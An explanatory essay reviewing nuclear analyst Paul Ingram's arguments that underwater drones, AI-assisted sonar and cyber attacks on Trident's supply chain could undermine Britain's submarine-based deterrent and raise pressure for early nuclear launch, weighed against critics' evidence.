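# Paul Ingram on emerging technologies, strategic stability and nuclear escalation

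## Paul Ingram's work and the idea of strategic stability

Paul Ingram is a nuclear policy analyst who led the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank in London, from 2007 to 2019. He is now a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Most of his work concerns nuclear deterrence, the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. His central claim is that deterrence depends on leaders trusting that their weapons will survive and respond to orders, and trusting the information they receive in a crisis. He argues that new technologies are eroding both kinds of trust.

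Abaimov and Ingram (2017) argue in *Hacking UK Trident* that the mere possibility of a cyber attack could weaken a government's belief that it can retaliate, even before anyone sinks a submarine or takes over a missile. Supporters of deterrence also think belief matters. In *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan*, a paper on a British official who helped shape allied nuclear doctrine, Stirrup stresses that owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter adversaries, who must also believe that Britain might use them.

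### Career and main writings

Ingram told CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022) that he began as a teenage anti-nuclear campaigner in the early 1980s. He later sat on Oxford City Council as a Green and taught at the Open University on systems approaches, which study how the parts of a complex problem interact. By his account in *Transition of BASIC leadership* (2019), he joined BASIC as a senior analyst in 2002 and became its executive director in late 2007. BASIC first appointed him co-executive director, in charge of its London office.

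From 2011 to 2014 he set up and ran the Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry into British nuclear weapons policy. Senior politicians Des Browne (Labour), Malcolm Rifkind (Conservative) and Menzies Campbell (Liberal Democrat) chaired it. The conclusions are those of the eight members named in BASIC's *The Trident Commission*, who did not include Ingram. The members recommended that Britain keep nuclear weapons and, according to BASIC's *Trident Commission* announcement of July 2014, saw no benefit in choosing a different platform or delivery system. Eighteen months later, Ingram warned in his own name that the platform might soon stop working.

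In 2018 and 2019 he and his BASIC team worked with Swedish foreign ministry officials on the Stepping Stones approach, a plan for nuclear disarmament through small, politically feasible steps. By the time *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (Ingram, 2021) appeared, he was academic programme manager at CSER. He also advises the Oxford Process, an independent conflict-resolution organisation, which lists him as a strategic analyst in his profile and as a strategic advisor on its team page.

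Ingram sets out his argument about technology and deterrence in five texts. In *Will Trident Still Work in the Future?* (2016), a four-page briefing, he contended that underwater drones and better sensors would expose submarines that had always relied on hiding. *Hacking UK Trident* (2017), which he wrote with Stanislav Abaimov, then a doctoral researcher in cyber security, is by far the longest of the five. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023) reports an opinion poll that asked how people would want their governments to respond to a nuclear attack. In *The extreme nature of nuclear deterrence* (2024), Ingram and the nuclear weapons writer Ward Wilson questioned deterrence itself. He returned to the submarines in *Is Trident sunk?* (2025), an article for the online magazine UnHerd.

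He discusses only two technological subjects at length, submarine detection and cyber attack. The 2024 essay mentions artificial intelligence once, in passing, as an example of the disruptive technologies that governments need to manage together. The 2025 article discusses autonomous drones and networked sensors without naming AI. None of the five texts discusses hypersonic missiles, which combine very high speed with the ability to manoeuvre, in any depth.

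Other people wrote some of the research that BASIC published on these subjects. The organisation began a programme on threats to missile submarines in 2015 with British Pugwash, a scientists' group concerned with weapons and war. David Hambling wrote its 2016 study of unmanned systems in submarine hunting. BASIC's *Technological Risk* page also includes Marina Favaro's forecasts about cyber and space technologies and Peter Rautenbach's work on long-range conventional strike weapons.

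### Stability, second strikes and command

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. Some definitions leave out the arms race. For example, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe rivals who deter each other and lack any incentive to escalate during a conflict. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation.

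A made-up example shows where that pressure comes from. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its enemy struck first, and 90 if it struck first itself, because the enemy would retaliate with its surviving weapons. If it waits, it suffers damage only if the enemy attacks, so striking first reduces its expected damage only when the chance of an attack exceeds 90%. If a surprise strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the damage to 20, that threshold would fall to 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to fear an attack if it thinks the other fears one.

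Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, keeps the threshold high. It requires weapons that survive the attack, as well as nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send nuclear orders.

Britain's launch arrangements, as Abaimov and Ingram describe them, depend heavily on information. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. The order passes to an operations room at Northwood, the naval headquarters outside London, and then to the submarine, where two officers must authenticate each stage. If the captain has reason to believe that an attack has destroyed the government, he opens a handwritten letter from the prime minister, the "letter of last resort", and follows its instructions. Before doing so, he checks, among other things,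 whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. American missile submarines carry locks that open only with a code sent on the president's behalf. The Ministry of Defence chose not to fit such locks because a British crew must be able to fire after London has been destroyed. This makes retaliation more certain but leaves more to the judgement of a few people who may be cut off from the outside world.

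During the Cold War, planners generally assumed that only nuclear weapons could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin see new technology weakening that assumption. If cyber weapons or precise conventional missiles could also destroy those forces, an attacker might gamble that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. They also give reasons not to overstate the danger. Better surveillance can buy leaders time, good cyber security protects the channels they use to send orders, and the new weapons both sides have used in Ukraine have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. Their contributors remain pessimistic about the short to medium term.

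### How nuclear use could come about

Deliberate nuclear use happens when someone with the authority to order it decides to do so. The 2023 poll used a fictional scenario in which Ukrainian missiles damage an oil refinery and other infrastructure in Russia, and Russia responds by detonating three 15-kiloton weapons over largely rural Ukraine. Each weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

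Unauthorised use means that someone launches a weapon without that authority. Abaimov and Ingram give the example of an attacker who steals launch codes and transmits them to a submarine, which they call the worst case and highly unlikely. In accidental use, nobody decides to use a weapon. For example, a software fault might set off a warhead while the missile is still in its launch tube.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's actions affect the other in unintended or unforeseen ways and make a conflict more severe. For example, a state might break into a rival navy's computers to gather intelligence, and the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming attack and put its nuclear forces on alert. Abaimov and Ingram think such interference would make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack and would encourage early launch.

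Such a process can end in deliberate use, the outcome that worries Ingram most in the 2025 article. He imagines a prime minister who learns in a crisis that an enemy may be about to destroy Britain's submarines, and who might be tempted to launch everything first. Ingram calls this a "use-it-or-lose-it situation". The order would be deliberate and lawful in form, even if the enemy had only meant to follow the submarine. Ingram does not discuss what limits this temptation. Launching would invite the destruction of Britain, while losing a submarine would be grave but would not destroy the country, so the argument for launching is strong only if the prime minister already believes that a nuclear attack is coming.

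Ingram sees little evidence that leaders could stop a nuclear exchange once a few weapons had gone off. He explored one influence on their choices by polling 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each group first spent a minute looking at graphics about nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. About 21% of those who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia in each country, compared with 17% or 18% of those who had. The gap is small for groups of 750, and the evidence for it is stronger when the two countries are combined than in either alone.

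Ingram concludes that deterrence becomes less predictable if decision-makers do not know the largest consequences of nuclear war. The poll tested members of the public, though, rather than decision-makers. Its result also suggests that this knowledge could weaken deterrence. If knowing about nuclear winter makes a country less willing to retaliate, an adversary who notices may find its threat less believable.

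### Why submarines, and why Britain

*Unstable, Uncertain, Unaware*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, traces the case for basing nuclear missiles at sea to the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter. He counted survivability among his principles of deterrence and thought mobile, concealed platforms had a particular advantage. An enemy can locate an airfield or a missile silo in advance, but a missile submarine, a nuclear-powered vessel carrying nuclear ballistic missiles, reveals its position only when it fires. An attacker therefore cannot expect to escape retaliation, and the submarine's own government can wait to fire because it expects its missiles to survive an attack. Both effects reduce the pressure to fire first. Abaimov and Ingram accept this history, writing that people have assumed for over half a century that these submarines were effectively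 invulnerable, and that they steadied relations between Washington and Moscow.

Britain relies more on that assumption than most nuclear powers do. Trident, its nuclear weapon system, consists of American-built missiles and British warheads on four Vanguard-class submarines based near Glasgow. According to Abaimov and Ingram, as of 2017 a submarine on patrol carried eight missiles and forty warheads. Britain draws the missiles from a common pool at Kings Bay, Georgia, where the United States has sole control of their maintenance. Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) points out that the arrangement still leaves Britain exposed to political trouble in the United States.

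The Royal Navy keeps at least one of its four nuclear-armed submarines at sea at all times. Another is usually in maintenance, and the remaining two are in port or on exercises. The submarine on patrol moves at about walking pace through an area of several thousand square miles, and only three or four people on board know exactly where it is. It receives radio messages but sends them only in an extreme emergency. RUSI notes that British deterrence often relies on this single vessel. A country with several submarines at sea could lose one and still retaliate from the others. If an enemy found and destroyed Britain's only submarine on patrol, any retaliation would have to come from submarines in port, whose location is known.

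The fleet is also under strain. The Telegraph's *US nuclear submarines are disappearing from the Atlantic* describes the Vanguards as in service beyond their time. Their replacements, the Dreadnought class, should start patrols in the early 2030s. In February 2024 the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, confirmed that a test launch of a British Trident missile had failed. Dorman (2024), in *The second failed Trident test*, called such failures inevitably embarrassing. They matter because the system works partly by reputation, but two failed tests are weak evidence of how often the missile would fail in use.

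Britain's reliance on Trident now has a partial exception. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs as part of NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Ingram speculated that the purchase might be insurance against a loss of confidence in the submarines. The aircraft could not replace Trident as an independent force, because the bombs stay under American control until the United States releases them in wartime.

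### Doubts about deterrence itself

In his warnings about submarines, Ingram accepts the aims of deterrence and questions whether the equipment can meet them. In an essay published by the European Leadership Network, he and Wilson address a problem with deterrence itself. They accept that nuclear threats are frightening enough to work, and mention the common view that these threats have kept Russia from attacking NATO and NATO from sending troops to Ukraine. But because a threat deters only if the state making it is visibly ready to carry it out, they infer that the risk of nuclear war is "baked into nuclear deterrence". In their view, this is also why proposals to reduce the risk, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, keep meeting the objection that they would weaken the threat.

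They also argue that deterrence does harm even when it succeeds. Someone whose neighbour has threatened to kill his family will find it hard to trust or work with that neighbour afterwards. States that threaten one another with annihilation, they argue, likewise become less able to cooperate on climate change, weapons control and other common dangers. They see Vladimir Putin's nuclear reminders in early 2022 as the apparent root of European resentment towards him. That is hard to accept, since he was invading Ukraine at the time, which would be enough to explain the resentment. Ingram's own poll report also contains a counterexample to the broader argument, the meetings in 1985 and 1986 at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed disarmament although each could destroy the other's country.

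The opposing view is that mutual vulnerability has prevented war between great powers. Trinkunas and Lin trace it to the 1950s and 1960s, when scholars and officials, after two world wars, saw nuclear weapons as a technology that could make such wars unwinnable. The Trident Commission likewise concluded that strategic deterrence plays a stabilising role globally, and Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the German research institute SWP, calls deterrence hazardous but legitimate and indispensable. On this view, the risk that Wilson and Ingram describe is real but has to be accepted to avoid something worse.

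The United States and Russia have never fought each other directly in the nuclear age, but we cannot know whether peace would have held without nuclear weapons. Nor did the two governments simply accept mutual vulnerability. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never truly accepted that its adversaries' weapons should deter it, and planned during the Cold War for a nuclear war it could win. Wilson and Ingram argue that nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945 because they are too large and destructive to be useful in fighting wars. A defender of deterrence could agree and add that this destructiveness is why great powers have avoided fighting each other.

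The dispute matters less to Ingram's case about technology than it may seem. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons have kept the peace has, if anything, more reason than Ingram does to worry that an enemy could find the submarines that carry them.

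## Whether missile submarines can stay hidden

In his January 2016 briefing, Ingram argued that submarines were losing their ability to hide and that Trident might stop working within 20 years. Ingram (2025) gave a slightly earlier date in UnHerd, writing that the Dreadnoughts could be redundant before their first patrol, which was then about seven years away.

Ingram argues from four premises that a crisis could put a prime minister under "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure. First, a missile submarine depends on stealth, because it is slow and even an indirect explosion can disable it. Second, the equipment for hunting submarines improves faster than submarines do. Dreadnought takes 25 years to produce, so much of its design will be out of date when it enters service, while navies can keep replacing cheap, networked drones and sensors. Third, countermeasures will not offset this advantage. Fourth,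 a submarine that an enemy can track is a tempting target, because disabling it in mid-ocean carries less risk than striking Britain.

BASIC, British Pugwash and the University of Leicester held a conference on the subject in London in September 2016. It ended without a clear consensus, according to BASIC's *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs* (SSBNs are missile submarines). Most panellists doubted that the new technologies would be "make or break" for the British replacement programme, but they generally agreed that governments should watch the technologies closely. In the fuller report by Naughton and Brixey-Williams, *Impact of emerging technologies on the future of SSBNs*, Ingram is more cautious than he had been in January. He told the meeting that nobody could count on either continued stealth or a technical revolution, and that the task was to manage the risk.

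### How navies search

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sonar. With passive sonar, they listen for noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. This does not reveal the listener, but it gives only the direction of the sound and at best a rough distance. With active sonar, they send out a pulse and listen for the echo, which can expose even a submarine that makes almost no noise. However, Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine, which gives it a chance to avoid the searcher.

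Stefanick, a fellow of the Brookings Institution, thinks passive detection ranges are shrinking as submarines become quieter. He points to underwater collisions as a sign of how hard it is for one submarine to hear another. In 2009 two missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

Some active systems cover very large areas. Nicholas Makris of MIT told the 2016 conference that his team could image an area 100 km across every 90 seconds, and had picked out fish shoals and an inflated fire hose about 10 metres long. With passive equipment, the team had located whales across a region 400 km wide, though whales call loudly and submarine crews try to stay silent.

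Other detection methods do not use sound. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. David Caplin, a physicist at Imperial College London, told the conference that a very sensitive magnetometer might register a submarine from about 30 km away, but that the signal would be hard to separate from the Earth's own field. Magnetic detectors on aircraft have a practical range of about 500 metres. Lasers reach depths of up to 200 metres, according to *Non-acoustic submarine detection*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A submarine's wake can also disturb the surface enough for radar to detect it in some conditions. Stefanick found no evidence that this works reliably against missile submarines moving slowly at great depth.

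Combining sensors could reduce false alarms. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand readings. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm at once only once in a million readings. But real errors are often related, and a rule that requires both sensors to agree will miss submarines that only one can detect. AI can help by searching large amounts of data for faint patterns and weighing the sensors' readings against each other.

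Companies and navies are already testing such systems. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*, describes a group of drones whose data goes to an AI tool called Lura. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that in 2026 the US Navy tried AI-powered sonar against submarines during a multinational exercise in the Pacific. Both cases support Ingram's view of where the technology is heading, but neither shows that anyone can find a missile submarine in the open ocean.

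### Finding, following and sinking

Ingram's briefing moves quickly from detecting a submarine to destroying it. But an attacker has to find the submarine, keep track of it and get a weapon to it, and could fail at any stage.

As an illustration, suppose a drone moves at 2 metres per second and detects every submarine within 1 km. In a day it would travel about 173 km and sweep a strip 2 km wide, or about 346 square km. Sweeping a million square km once a day would take about 2,900 such drones, or about 580 if each could detect submarines within 5 km.

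Cost alone would not rule this out. Russell Wynn of Britain's National Oceanography Centre told the conference that a large deep-water research drone cost around £1 million. At that price, 2,900 drones would cost £2.9 billion. In 2015, The Independent's *Trident* put the cost of the four new submarines at £31 billion, more than ten times as much. But drones able to hunt submarines might cost far more than research drones, and their owner would also have to maintain, recharge and replace them.

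The calculation also assumes that the submarine stays still. A moving submarine can enter water that the drones have already searched. Stefanick calculates that a random search for a moving target takes about three times as long as one full sweep to reach a 95% chance of success. The fleet in the example would therefore need three days, or three times as many drones to finish in one day. False alarms, breakdowns and enemy interference would increase the time or number of drones needed. The search area may also be much larger than the example assumes, because American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square km of ocean.

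An attacker who knew where to look would need far fewer drones. If a British submarine's patrol area covered 5,000 square miles, 38 of the short-range drones could sweep it in a day. Keeping the patrol area secret therefore matters a great deal, even for a very quiet submarine.

An attacker might also avoid the search by waiting outside the submarine's base. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, who led BASIC's project on undersea technology, told the conference that detecting a submarine at a narrow passage and then following it was much more efficient. He thought reliable trailing might become technically possible within a decade or so. Trailing is a more plausible threat to Britain than a search of the whole Atlantic, because all its missile submarines use one base. But Britain can also concentrate its defences there. The defence analyst Paul Schulte told the same conference that a hostile drone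 caught in British waters would cause an outcry in peacetime and would probably not last long in a crisis. The navy could also check whether anything was following a departing submarine, which is known as "delousing".

Keeping track of a submarine is difficult too. If it moves at 1.5 metres per second and its pursuer loses it for six hours, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,300 square km. After a day the circle covers about 53,000 square km. Schulte argued that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a submarine's speed and range. Audience members replied that some American and Chinese drones could already keep up with a submarine on patrol, and that a submarine that sped up to escape would make more noise. Several drones could also take turns following a submarine.

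Such a relay requires the drones to communicate, which is hard underwater. One company's radio equipment sent about 100 bits per second over roughly 40 metres of seawater. Sound carries farther but also transmits data slowly, and a drone that surfaces to use a satellite may report hours late. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings on the "basic problems of physics" that limit the drones' speed, range and communications. Stefanick adds that communicating can reveal the drones' presence. He thinks drones are unlikely to be able to follow missile submarines reliably and secretly over the next decade or two.

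Ingram wrote that an attacker could strike from long range once it had the submarine's coordinates, but those coordinates go out of date quickly. If a weapon took half an hour to arrive, even a submarine moving at walking pace could be 2.7 km from its reported position. A drone could carry a weapon itself, but Schulte doubted that an order could reach it in time to stop a missile launch.

### Whether the hunters are pulling ahead

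Ingram's briefing contains good evidence that submarines are slow to build. In 2006 the government planned to have the first new one in service in 2024. In 2010 it moved the date to 2028, and in 2015 to the early 2030s. Each time, the submarine was about 18 years away. Naughton and Brixey-Williams expect submarine-hunting technology to go through dozens or hundreds of versions during a new submarine's lifetime, while the submarine has only a handful of major changes.

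Large drones can take years to develop. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca, an extra-large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late, and that the Manta Ray, another large American project, may take a decade to become operational. Navies can buy small drones more quickly, but these generally lack the endurance for a long pursuit in mid-ocean.

Sceptics also note that people have predicted transparent oceans before. At a Pugwash meeting in the early 1970s, a scientist reported that new technology "virtually removes all the technical barriers" to watching the whole ocean for submarines. Ingram acknowledges that such predictions failed but thinks it complacent to assume they always will. He has a point, since nobody in the 1970s had cheap drones or modern computing. Still, progress since 2016 has been slower than many people hoped. A British Pugwash workshop that year reported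 that developers aimed to sense the entire ocean within five to ten years, but Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) describes the seas as still "far from transparent".

Ingram accepts that drones could protect submarines or act as decoys, but he expects the hunters to win anyway through their numbers and computing power. Conference participants partly supported him, saying they thought that cancelling noise along an entire hull would be extremely hard and that jamming an enemy's sensors could reveal that a submarine was nearby.

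Stefanick's main objection is that the same technology helps the defender more. A country can install and maintain sensors in nearby waters more easily than an enemy can operate them far from home, and the longer an intruder searches, the more likely those sensors are to detect it. If they find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds submarines, the defender has a 75% chance of detecting the intruder first. Britain is planning a network of this kind, which FPRI's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes as combining frigates, drones and AI-enabled listening equipment across the North Atlantic, especially between Greenland, Iceland and the UK.

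Stefanick studied the United States, Russia and China, though, and he is optimistic partly because a whole fleet is hard to destroy. If an enemy has a 50% chance of finding any one submarine, independently of the others, its chance of finding all of ten submarines is less than one in a thousand. If a country has only one submarine at sea, the enemy's chance of finding it is still 50%.

Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence against Ingram. He examined the technologies at the centre of the debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and then only gradually. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk on the research, he explained that quantum sensors and advanced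 acoustic sensors do not overcome what currently limits detection. This fits Caplin's point that making magnetometers more sensitive does little to separate a submarine from its background. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what Sanchez thinks plausible. He based his judgement of AI on results in the unclassified literature, so it is weaker evidence about secret systems or what AI may be able to do decades from now.

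Other researchers agree with Ingram. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, a 2020 report for the ANU School of Cybernetics, is subtitled "The Coming SSBN Counter-Detection Task May Be Insuperable". A 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar.

In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer write that China is also building a network of sensors from the seabed to space. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese study that found an AI-driven hunting system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, it seems to describe a submarine that hunters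 are already pursuing, and they would still need a way to find one in the Atlantic.

The published evidence favours Ingram's critics, at least for the Dreadnoughts' first years of service. It is less reassuring about the 2050s, when the Navy still expects to be using the submarines.

### Attack and the pressure to launch

Ingram's claim that a submarine would be a tempting target is somewhat persuasive, because sinking one would kill its crew but no civilians, and Britain might hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons. But the attacker would be taking an enormous risk. Schulte argued that an attack could provoke the nuclear retaliation it was meant to prevent, and asked whether anyone could expect to destroy the British, American and French submarines at once. Nick Ritchie, a University of York academic who is critical of the official case for Trident, also thought Russia would find the risk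 unacceptable. He said that in a crisis the British submarine would be ready to fire within 15 minutes.

That readiness may discourage an attack, but it also makes possible the early launch that Ingram fears. The pressure to launch would come from the prime minister's belief that the enemy had found the submarine. A drone that followed it unnoticed would therefore create no pressure. A false report might, even if submarines remained hard to find. If there was time, the prime minister would have safer options than launching, such as ordering the submarine to move or sending another to sea.

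The pressure may be greater on Russia or China. Stefanick explains that both countries keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, partly because American attack submarines could detect them as they left port. In a conventional war, American forces hunting ordinary submarines in those waters could also threaten the missile submarines. BASIC warned that tensions would probably rise if NATO built large numbers of drones to follow Russian missile submarines. Ingram asked the 2016 conference whether such an advantage might tempt the United States to seek strategic dominance.

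### Ingram's advice on new submarines

In 2016 Ingram called for an urgent review of the risks before the government made any further major investment in replacing the Vanguards. He complained that a 2013 official study of alternatives had only one sentence on the vulnerability of submarines. According to that sentence, tracking might improve, but submarines would probably remain much harder to follow than ships or fixed sites. Parliament voted for the replacement programme later in 2016. Ingram estimated that the government had spent about £25 billion on it by 2025, and he thought officials were highly unlikely to abandon it.

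Tom McKane, a former director general for security policy at the Ministry of Defence, asked at the 2016 conference what other system would give Britain a better second-strike option. Since aircraft and missile silos are easier to find, his question is a strong objection to cancelling the submarines, but a weaker one to a review, which could compare the risks of each system.

Ingram phrased his speculation about the F-35A purchase as a question and offered no evidence that officials had lost confidence in the submarines. He also mentioned other possible motives, including lobbying by the Royal Air Force and a wish to please Donald Trump.

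The 2025 Strategic Defence Review said the government should define the requirement for the nuclear system that will replace the Dreadnought submarines within the current parliament, about 30 years before they are due to retire. Ingram called fixing the system so far ahead "strategic and technological madness". He also thought that planning nuclear weapons for 2060 to 2085 was hard to reconcile with Britain's treaty obligation to negotiate towards disarmament.

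The government could define a requirement without choosing another submarine, so the review's wording may leave more options open than Ingram suggests. His advice would also be difficult to carry out, because if the next system takes 25 years to build, as he says Dreadnought has, the government cannot wait much beyond the early 2030s without risking a gap when the Dreadnoughts retire. To decide later, it would need a nuclear system it could build much faster, and Ingram does not propose one.

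## How cyber attacks, AI and faster missiles could mislead leaders in a crisis

An enemy that cannot find a submarine might still tamper with its computers before it sails. Abaimov and Ingram examined this danger in *Hacking UK Trident*. BASIC published the paper in June 2017, a month after the WannaCry attack locked computers in about 150 countries, including hospital computers.

### What an air gap protects

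A submarine on patrol is air-gapped, meaning that its computer systems are physically separated from the internet and other outside networks, apart from the simple radio messages it receives. Officials have sometimes said that this makes Trident safe from hacking. Abaimov and Ingram call that claim false and complacent, although they agree that isolation severely limits what an outsider can do to a submarine at sea.

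Each submarine spends about 30–45% of its time at sea. Many people and companies work on it the rest of the time, and for years before its first patrol. Contractors build its parts, and engineers replace equipment and load new software. American companies, each with its own subcontractors, make and maintain the missiles. British staff maintain the warheads in Berkshire and send them to Scotland by road. Someone who corrupted a component or a software update at any of these points would not need a connection to the submarine later.

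The paper's main precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that subcontractors unknowingly carried into Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where it damaged equipment. The paper also cites a Trident crew member whose public complaints about lax security in 2015 included that he and others had often boarded without anyone checking their bags. If he was right, some of the rules that protect the air gap were largely unenforced.

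Long building times add to the problem. Abaimov and Ingram expected the first Dreadnought to begin its first patrol about 15 years after its design was finalised. By then its software will be several generations old, and attackers may have found flaws in similar software used elsewhere. Updates can fix those flaws, but each one is another opportunity to tamper with the software.

### Who could attack, and what they could do

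Abaimov and Ingram thought other states were the main threat, because an attack would need money, patience, good intelligence and a reason to choose this target. Terrorists could cause the harm they wanted by attacking something easier, and activists and criminals seemed to them to lack the skill. But they did not rule out every other group, writing that such attacks were beyond "all but the most well-resourced" of them.

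AI has weakened the part of this argument about skill. Models can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws, which required rare specialists in 2017. That probably makes it easier for criminals to steal information from the companies that supply Trident. But a model cannot provide an insider at a shipyard, and attackers would still struggle to rehearse against secret equipment they had never seen. The original judgement about sabotaging a submarine therefore still looks sound. AI also helps states attack other countries' systems and find flaws in their own.

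The authors think an unauthorised launch is highly unlikely. It would take exceptionally skilled hackers and a large intelligence operation, probably one designed to look like the work of another country. The two officers who authenticate each stage would have to accept a false order as genuine. The electronics that control the missiles are also separate from those that run the submarine, and the crew fires with a mechanical trigger modelled on a Colt 45 pistol. These protections do not cover the missile's own electronics, so the authors still worry that tampering could make a missile fail or go off course.

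They think an attacker would be more likely to try to disable the reactor or the missile controls, or make the submarine easier to detect. Malicious software could stay hidden for years and activate only in a war.

### False confidence and early launch

An attacker may know that a weapon no longer works while its owner still believes it does. The authors cite Israel's reported use of a system called Suter to disrupt Syria's air defences before Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In a nuclear crisis, a government in Syria's position might stand firm because it trusted a threat that its enemy no longer believed, and each side would then expect the other to back down.

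The attacker could also be wrong about whether its sabotage will work. It may be unable to test the sabotage without revealing it, and the defender may have replaced the affected part during routine maintenance. Suppose a state thinks it has cut the chance of nuclear retaliation to 10%, when the true chance is 70%. It values a successful attack at 20 units, backing down at zero and retaliation at −100. At 10%, the expected value of attacking is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or +8, which is better than backing down. At 70%, it is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 100, or −64. The state would attack because of its mistake, and the defender could not correct that mistake because it does not know about the sabotage.

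With these numbers, the state attacks whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 17%. If retaliation cost 1,000 units, which may be more realistic for nuclear weapons, the threshold would be about 2%, and even the mistaken state would not attack. False confidence is therefore most dangerous when an attacker is almost certain that its sabotage has worked, or when it takes a smaller risk that it expects to control. Abaimov and Ingram seem to mean the second case when they warn of leaders "overplaying their hands in a crisis".

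A crew may also be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. In June 2016 HMS Vengeance test-fired a Trident missile off Florida, but the missile's data contained anomalies and it had to be destroyed. People familiar with the system suspected a guidance fault. Abaimov and Ingram point out that a hack could have looked the same, and say there was no strong evidence either way. Engineers can take months to investigate a failed test, but a captain whose instruments failed during a crisis would have much less time, and calling for help could reveal the submarine's position. Even if investigators found signs of an attack, they might blame the wrong country.

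Abaimov and Ingram suggest that commanders who distrust their instruments may be reluctant to fire, even after receiving what looks like a genuine order, and that this could strengthen the informal taboo against using nuclear weapons. They think commanders would more likely feel pressure to fire early, while they still controlled their weapons, but give little evidence for this.

In Britain the prime minister would face most of the pressure, although a submarine captain who lost communications might wonder whether the government had been destroyed. Caution is also risky, because an enemy that expected British commanders to hesitate would have less to fear from attacking.

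The authors also describe a "cyber-security dilemma". A country's defenders may need to break into attackers' systems to learn what they are planning, so rivals end up penetrating each other's nuclear systems partly to protect their own. These intrusions could cause inadvertent escalation even if neither side wanted an advantage.

### The evidence and the authors' advice

In March 2016, after newspapers reported a possible cyber threat to Trident, the Ministry of Defence said that it continually assessed the security of the whole programme, including against cyber attack. Publishing details could help an attacker, but without them outsiders cannot check the assurance. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, endorsed *Hacking UK Trident* and said it was "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine that nuclear systems were immune. His support shows that the concern was not limited to outsiders, although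 he did not disclose any incident.

Abaimov and Ingram used only public information and said that their conclusions could not be final. They identified possible weaknesses and pointed to successful attacks on other systems, but they did not show that anyone had compromised a Trident submarine. Stuxnet is evidence that isolating a system can fail to protect it, but not of how often this would happen to a navy that expects such attacks.

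This is enough to support their claim that nobody can guarantee Trident is free from tampering. Their prediction that new cyber technology will "inevitably" reduce confidence in future patrols is less well supported. Britain has kept investing in missile submarines since 2017, which suggests that officials either are less worried than the authors expected or see no better alternative.

The authors advise the government to give cyber protection the highest priority throughout the construction of the Dreadnoughts, including at small suppliers. They warn that this will be expensive and may not work. They also want designers to assume that someone has already compromised the network, and to provide backups, recovery procedures and plans for limiting the damage. Besides protecting the equipment, these measures could make a crisis safer, because a captain who can independently check a suspicious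 reading has less reason to treat a fault as the start of an attack.

Their remaining advice is to consider cyber risk when choosing weapons and the vehicles that carry them. This would not necessarily count against submarines, which Abaimov and Ingram acknowledge may be more secure than other nuclear forces because of their isolation at sea. But they think a loss of confidence in submarines would matter more, because countries depend on them for retaliation.

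### AI in warning and advice

Ingram is known to have discussed AI in nuclear command only twice, in his passing mention of AI in 2024 and in a Daily Express US interview for which CSER gives only the subject. He has no known work devoted to hypersonic missiles. His CSER colleagues have written more. For example, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways military AI could increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

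In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security at Stanford University, writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch. He is more concerned about the information that reaches the person who decides. A machine learning system finds patterns in data by adjusting a vast number of internal values, and people generally cannot tell from those values why it reached a conclusion. A prime minister told that an attack was 95% likely might have no way to check the reasoning.

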